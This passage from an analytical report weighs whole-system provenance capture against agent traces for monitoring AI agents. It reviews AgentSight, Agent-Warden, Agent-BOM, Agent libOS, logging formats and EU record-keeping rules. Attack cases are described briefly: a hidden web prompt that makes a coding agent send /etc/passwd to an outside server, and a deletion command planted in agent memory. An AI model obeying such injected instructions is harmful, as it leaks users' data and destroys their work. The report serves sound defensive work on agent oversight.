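But the operator doesn't always bear the loss. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its own systems even though it had not run the agents. An operator who expects others to suffer most of the damage has less reason to pay for capture, unless customers, courts or regulators demand it.

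Capture might also delay an agent less than it delays a busy server, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for a model that usually runs on another machine. As an illustration, assume that an hour-long coding session consists of 40 minutes of waiting for the model and 20 minutes of running tools. CamFlow's 2017 tests found a 2% slowdown when building the Linux kernel. If capture slows all the tools by 2% and doesn't affect the model, the added time is

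20 minutes × 0.02 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds.

That is 0.7% of the session, which few developers would notice. The next table varies both assumptions. The 5.8% slowdown is eAudit's average excluding the tests designed to issue system calls as fast as possible, and the 18% slowdown is its average including them.

| Time spent running tools | 2% slowdown | 5.8% slowdown | 18% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
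| 10 minutes | 12 seconds | 35 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 24 seconds | 1 minute 10 seconds | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 48 seconds | 2 minutes 19 seconds | 7 minutes 12 seconds |

These figures are calculated, not measured in real sessions. They also describe the developer's delay rather than the server capacity the operator loses. If 30 such agents share a server, about ten will be running tools at any moment, and those ten may keep the processors busy. If they do, the server loses the full 2% of its capacity, however long each agent waits for its model.

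### AgentSight

Researchers have built at least two prototypes that record agents' actions at the operating-system level. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight* to connect an agent's instructions with their effects. A conventional collector may record that a shell wrote to a file without showing whether the user had asked for it, while an agent trace may show the request but not the write.

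AgentSight uses eBPF to collect both. It attaches probes to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the functions programs call to exchange encrypted data through libraries such as OpenSSL. The data is in plain text there, so AgentSight can copy the prompts and the model's replies without changing the agent. Other probes in the kernel record events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection. A kernel filter discards events from any process that isn't the agent or one of its descendants.

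AgentSight then uses three clues to match kernel events to the model's replies:

- **Ancestry.** It keeps a tree of processes, so it can follow a command back to the agent through several generations.
- **Timing.** It looks for events that occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply.
- **Content.** It looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply in the details of later system calls.

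A second language model reads the combined log, explains what happened and scores how suspicious it looks. Timing could mislead the model when an agent runs several commands at once, since an event may closely follow an unrelated reply.

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

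| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead of 2.9% is just under the 3% that security managers wanted, but the figure isn't very reliable. Compiling probably causes far more kernel events than writing a short program, yet it slowed down least. Copying the model's traffic may account for most of the overhead, or the model may have taken longer to reply in some runs. It is hard to tell with three runs of each task and no figures for how much they varied.

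The team also tried AgentSight on three problems. In the first, an agent building a C project followed the project's instructions to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send `/etc/passwd`, which lists a machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, combined them into 37 and gave the sequence a high attack score. In the second, it detected an agent repeating a web search with the same mistake. In the third, it showed that six coding agents were delaying each other by locking files.

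These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many harmless sessions the second model would flag, and false alarms have made other detectors too expensive to use. The kernel events they name are also similar to those in endpoint telemetry. If those events are enough to supervise an agent, an EDR vendor could add the model's traffic to its existing sensor without recording every read and write.

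### Agent-Warden

AgentSight follows an agent's descendant processes, but an unrelated program may later use a file the agent wrote. Agent-Warden (Cui et al., September 2026) is designed to continue the trace through that file using marks.

Agent-Warden's probes run when a process starts another, loads a new program or exits, and after each read, write or rename of an ordinary file. Waiting until the operation has finished lets Agent-Warden ignore failed attempts. It can keep its marks in a table indexed by process number, which works on older kernels, or attach them to the kernel's data structures for processes and files. The table needs careful clearing because the kernel reuses process numbers, whereas an attached mark disappears with the structure that holds it.

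In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another program renamed it. A separate monitoring script on the same machine then read the renamed file with `cat`, a command that prints a file's contents. Agent-Warden connected all of these steps. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two machines and two ways of storing marks, and got the expected graph in all 120 runs.

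On the same task, Langfuse, which collects agent traces, recorded the agent's steps but did not connect them to the monitoring script. This result was almost certain, because Langfuse can follow work between programs only if each one reports to it, and the monitoring script did not. The test clearly shows what an agent trace can miss, but not how well Agent-Warden would work on a session whose correct graph nobody knew in advance.

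The graph also includes a link that may be false. The monitoring script ran `cat` to read the agent's file instead of opening the file itself. When a marked process exits, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, in case the parent used the result. That was useful here because it connected the script's log file to the agent, but the parent stays marked for as long as it runs. A developer who used `cat` to look at one of the agent's files would therefore mark their own command shell and every file it wrote afterwards. If the original parent has already exited, Agent-Warden may instead mark `systemd`, the process that starts most background services on many Linux machines.

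Agent-Warden's overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% comes from a separate synthetic test with no language model. On the faster machine, the test took only 1.57 seconds without Agent-Warden, and the slowdown was within the normal variation between runs. The test probably makes system calls far more often than a real coding session, so the slowdown in real use could be smaller, though a collector with wider coverage would do more work.

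Neither prototype would fully record the build script example. AgentSight should record the connection to the package server and the opening of the SSH settings, because the programs involved descend from the agent. When the developer committed code the next day, Git would not be a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would discard its events. Agent-Warden could connect the commit to the agent through the `pre-commit` file if the machine had not restarted and the kernel had kept the mark, but it would not have recorded the server that supplied the library.

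Neither paper reports any users other than the tool's developers. AgentSight's code is public, so other people may be running it. Several of Agent-Warden's developers work at China Greatwall Technology, a computer company, but their paper mentions no deployment there.

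## The case that AI agents leave the old obstacles in place

Companies usually already have a record of what their agents did, the agent trace. Endpoint telemetry limited demand for whole-system capture in security because teams could use it to answer most questions at a lower cost, and agent traces could have the same effect. Agents also do much of their work on other companies' machines, where a local collector can't record it, and operators can undo many local mistakes by restoring an earlier copy. On this view, agents give companies new reasons to keep records, but few of those reasons require whole-system capture.

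### Agent traces and their common format

Agent traces take little extra work to collect because the software that runs the agent has to read each command the model requests before running it. The log can also include the user's instruction and the model's stated reason for each step, neither of which a kernel collector records.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is developing a shared vocabulary for these logs. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can contain other spans. A session might be one `invoke_agent` span containing a span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

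OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the operation and the model provider, and recommends token counts. The chat history, the model's output and the list of available tools are opt-in. The document warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information and that tool definitions can be large. A company that keeps the defaults may therefore have a record of how long an agent ran but not of what anyone asked it to do.

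The format is also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions and, as of May 2026, found no public timetable for a stable one. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June. On 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

Developers may have to rename fields as the format changes, which is a milder version of the maintenance problem that PASS and LPM had. Operators don't have to replace a kernel to use the format.

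### Richer records from the agent's own software

Researchers have also designed agent records that link causes and effects, as a provenance graph does, without recording the whole machine.

#### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV data model to put an agent's prompts, model responses and tool calls in the same graph as the rest of a scientific workflow. A developer adds one line of code above each tool's function, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.

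The team tried the design on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, an analysis program scores them, and an agent chooses one. The graph connects that choice to the scores, the sensor data, the prompt and the previous layer's choice. If the agent chooses badly on layer 2, a scientist can look up the prompt and response for that decision and see which later layers it affected.

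A kernel collector would record files and network traffic, but not which data belonged to layer 2 of the print. However, PROV-AGENT misses anything that happens outside the functions and workflow tools that developers have connected to it. Its evaluation consisted of five example queries and did not measure overhead or how much the record missed. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

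#### Agent-BOM

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a graph with two layers for security audits. One layer lists what the agent has available, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. The other records what happens during a task, including the agent's goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Labels record details such as whether a source was trusted or whether a user confirmed an action.

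An audit rule has four parts: a starting point, a backward trace to find the source, a forward trace to find the effects, and conditions for judging whether the path breaks a security rule. In one test, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved and ran it. The graph connected the deletion to the original message across both sessions.

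The team tested Agent-BOM with OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and other tools. The four staged scenarios covered all ten risks on a standard list from OWASP, a software-security organisation. They show that the graph can represent such attacks, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary sessions. Some rules also depend on difficult judgements, such as whether the agent's goal has drifted from the user's request.

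Agent-BOM deliberately leaves out low-level system events. It also needs extra code inside the agent's software to capture details such as how the agent assembled its prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its graph will be incomplete if the software exposes too little information.

#### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer in which agents run, that both controls and records their actions. Before an agent changes anything through an outside service, the runtime checks the agent's permissions and records the intended action. It then sends the request and marks the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. The record links the model's request to the permission check, any human approval and the result.

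In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised effects and had an audit record for every effect the test counted. The test counted only effects known to have happened, so it could have missed some side effects. In 12 further runs with a real language model, all the agents completed their tasks safely. Zhang makes no claim about how much the runtime slows agents down.

Agent libOS does not try to record the whole machine. If it lets an agent start an ordinary program, that program can change files without going through the runtime again. The build script from the previous section could still install its hidden `pre-commit` file, and the runtime might record only that the agent had permission to run the script.

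### A file edit and a remote update

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to raise customer 4127's discount from 10% to 15%, both in the local file `prices.csv` and in a customer database hosted by another firm. The agent runs a script that updates the file correctly but also replaces `tax.csv`, a list of foreign tax rates, with an outdated copy. The agent then confuses two customer numbers and changes record 4172 in the database. That afternoon, an invoicing program on the same machine uses both files.

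The table assumes that the agent trace includes full messages, that the company copied the disk before and after the session, and that the hosting firm logs every change.

| Question | Whole-system record | Agent trace | Copies of the disk | Hosting firm's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the manager ask for? | No answer | The full request | No answer | No answer |
| What changed `tax.csv`? | The script | No answer unless the script printed a message | Only that the file changed | No answer |
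| What did `tax.csv` contain before? | No answer | No answer | The old contents | No answer |
| Which customer record did the agent change? | Only a connection to the hosting firm | 4172 | No answer | 4172 |
| Did the hosting firm save the change? | No answer | Only if its reply arrived | No answer | Yes |
| Which invoices may have the wrong tax? | Those that followed from reading the file | No answer | No answer | No answer |

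The agent trace is the only record that shows by itself that the customer number was wrong, because it contains both the request for 4127 and the change to 4172. Connecting the script to `tax.csv` and the affected invoices requires the whole-system record. Neither record contains the old tax rates, which the company needs to repair the file.

#### Where the local graph stops

CamFlow can continue a trace on a second computer if that computer also runs CamFlow. But a hosting firm has little reason to install a customer's collector, and it couldn't give one customer the provenance graph of a shared machine without exposing the others' activity. The customer therefore depends on whatever log the hosting firm provides.

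Encryption also hides the request's content from an ordinary kernel collector. A probe like AgentSight's could copy the request before encryption, but this would add application data to the system record, and the agent trace usually contains that data already.

A lost reply is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent sends the update and the connection fails before the hosting firm answers. The local records show that the agent sent something, but not whether the database changed. Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the request, because repeating a payment, for example, could pay someone twice. The hosting firm could check whether the database changed, but more detailed recording on the agent's machine would not reveal it.

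This objection is strongest for agents that mainly send email, update customer databases or manage cloud services. It is weaker for coding agents, which may spend most of a session changing files and running programs on one machine. Even these agents may finish by uploading the code to a remote repository, where other people and programs can use it.

Hosting firms' logs have gaps too. If the agent uses the manager's account, the log may show only that the manager changed record 4172. A reliable agent trace can show that the agent made the change, and a local record of the connection at that time would support the trace.

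### Whether anyone authorised the change

A provenance graph can show that an agent's command deleted a file, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. Li and colleagues point out that the same deletion could follow a user's request or a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

Agent traces are better suited to this question, and Agent libOS can link an action to the specific approval that allowed it. But people often give vague instructions. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up this folder", even a full trace may not settle whether the request included deleting old test results.

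An agent trace may also be false or incomplete, as METR found after the July incident. Agent-BOM assumes that attackers can't tamper with its collection software, and an administrator with access to Agent libOS's database can alter its evidence. A kernel record may therefore be most useful for checking the agent trace rather than replacing it.

### Dependency explosion in the model's context

Agents could make dependency explosion worse. A language model bases each response on the text it has been given so far, which may include every file it has read in the session. An investigator can't easily tell which parts of that text affected a particular response.

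If an agent reads 40 documents and then writes ten reports, a provenance graph that cautiously assumes every document influenced every report has 400 links. Versioning doesn't help, because the agent read all the documents before it wrote the first report. Dividing the work into units, as TRACE does, doesn't help much either if the model carries the same context from one report to the next.

Richer agent records don't remove this problem. Agent libOS keeps every sensitivity label from the model's context, even if the model appears to have ignored the labelled text. In PROV-AGENT's printing example, each decision uses the previous one, so a forward trace from a mistake in an early layer can reach every later layer, and a print can have thousands. The graph doesn't show whether the mistake still affected the last ones.

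Zhang cites research that identifies which inputs mattered by regenerating a response from a smaller context. A simple version would leave out one document at a time, which would take 40 extra runs for each report, or 400 for all ten. Operators could instead start a fresh agent for each report with only the relevant documents. That would reduce the false links in both agent traces and whole-system records.

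### Restoring an earlier copy

A snapshot is a copy of a disk's state at one moment. Many storage systems keep snapshots small by saving only the parts that later change, and developers often keep a version history of their code anyway. In the example, the company could restore `tax.csv` without knowing which program had damaged it.

When an agent runs in a temporary container, the operator may not need to restore anything. The operator can review the code the agent produced, keep what is wanted and delete the container. If every lasting change has to pass that review, most of what happened inside the container no longer matters.

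Restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse external effects, as Zhang notes of checkpoints in Agent libOS, so the company would still have to correct record 4172 through the hosting firm. Restoring the whole disk could also erase useful work people had done since the session. Snapshots also don't record reads, so they can't show whether the agent opened a confidential file and sent the contents to someone.

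Suppose the company issued 200 invoices before anyone noticed the old tax rates. Restoring `tax.csv` would correct future invoices but would not identify the wrong ones already issued. If the invoicing program runs separately for each invoice and reads the tax file only for foreign customers, a forward trace might pick out 30 invoices to check, whereas someone without the trace might have to check all 200.

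That saving depends on how the invoicing program works. If one process runs all day and reads the tax file once, dependency explosion links the file to every later invoice, and the trace could also return all 200. An employee who knew that only foreign invoices used those rates could find the 30 in the company's accounts without either record.

### The EU's record-keeping duty

A legal duty to keep whole-system records could create demand even if companies saw little benefit in them. The closest candidate is Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

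Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that fixes software tests normally would not.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

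Ordinary event logs would probably satisfy Article 12 when it takes effect. It requires event logging and does not mention a causal graph or an operating-system record. For a hiring agent, a suitable log might record each application, the model version, the ranking, any errors and whether a recruiter overruled the result. An operating-system record showing that the program read a file in 10,000 pieces would add little.

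The Act could be read more strictly for a high-risk agent that can run arbitrary commands, because its undisclosed changes to files could themselves create a risk. Even then, a regulator might accept a list of changed files. The Act's other provisions generally require providers and users to keep logs they control for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days common in EDR products. The law may therefore increase demand for longer storage more than for complete capture.

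### Measurements that would settle the disagreement

#### How many effects are visible on the host

The value of local capture depends partly on how many of an agent's lasting effects happen on the machine it runs on. A company could estimate this by sampling sessions at random and using disk copies and remote service logs to list every lasting change. It should report coding agents and office assistants separately, because their results are likely to differ widely.

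The company should also estimate how much each mistake would cost to fix, because counting all changes equally would be misleading. An agent might create 300 temporary files and send one wrong payment, so more than 99% of its changes would be local but nearly all the harm would be remote. If most of the cost came from remote changes, better logs from hosting firms would help more than a better local collector.

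#### How often agent traces miss them

To measure what agent traces miss, researchers could run a whole-system collector alongside the trace in ordinary sessions. They would count the lasting local changes that appeared only in the whole-system record, then ask reviewers which of these would have changed their decision to accept the agent's work. They would also need to test whether comparing copies of the disk reveals the same changes with less overhead.

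Suppose the trace misses a local change in 400 of 1,000 sessions, but only four of those changes matter and a disk comparison finds all four. The trace would have serious gaps, but whole-system capture would be useful only for explaining what caused the four changes. If the trace instead mostly missed an agent reading confidential files and sending them elsewhere, a disk comparison would find none of those transfers, and the case for whole-system capture would be much stronger.

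#### Who pays for storage and review

Once a company has counted the staff hours that the whole-system record saves, it can work out how often the record has to be useful to pay for itself:

break-even share of sessions = cost per session ÷ saving when the record is useful.

As an illustration, suppose storage costs $0.05 per session and a useful record saves two hours of work at $100 an hour.

| Review | Cost per session, including storage | How often the record must be useful |
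|---|---|---|
| Only after a problem | $0.05 | 1 session in 4,000 |
| A language model checks every session for $0.10 | $0.15 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| A person spends five minutes on every session | $8.38 | About 1 in 24 |

The $0.10 is SherAgent's maximum cost per investigation. The calculation leaves out the cost of slower programs and of maintaining the collector. Still, it shows that routine human review could cost far more than storage, as it did in security.

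The company should also record who does the repair work, because an operator has less reason to pay for records that mainly save other people's time. Contracts that make the operator pay for repairs would show whether demand for the records depends on who bears that cost.
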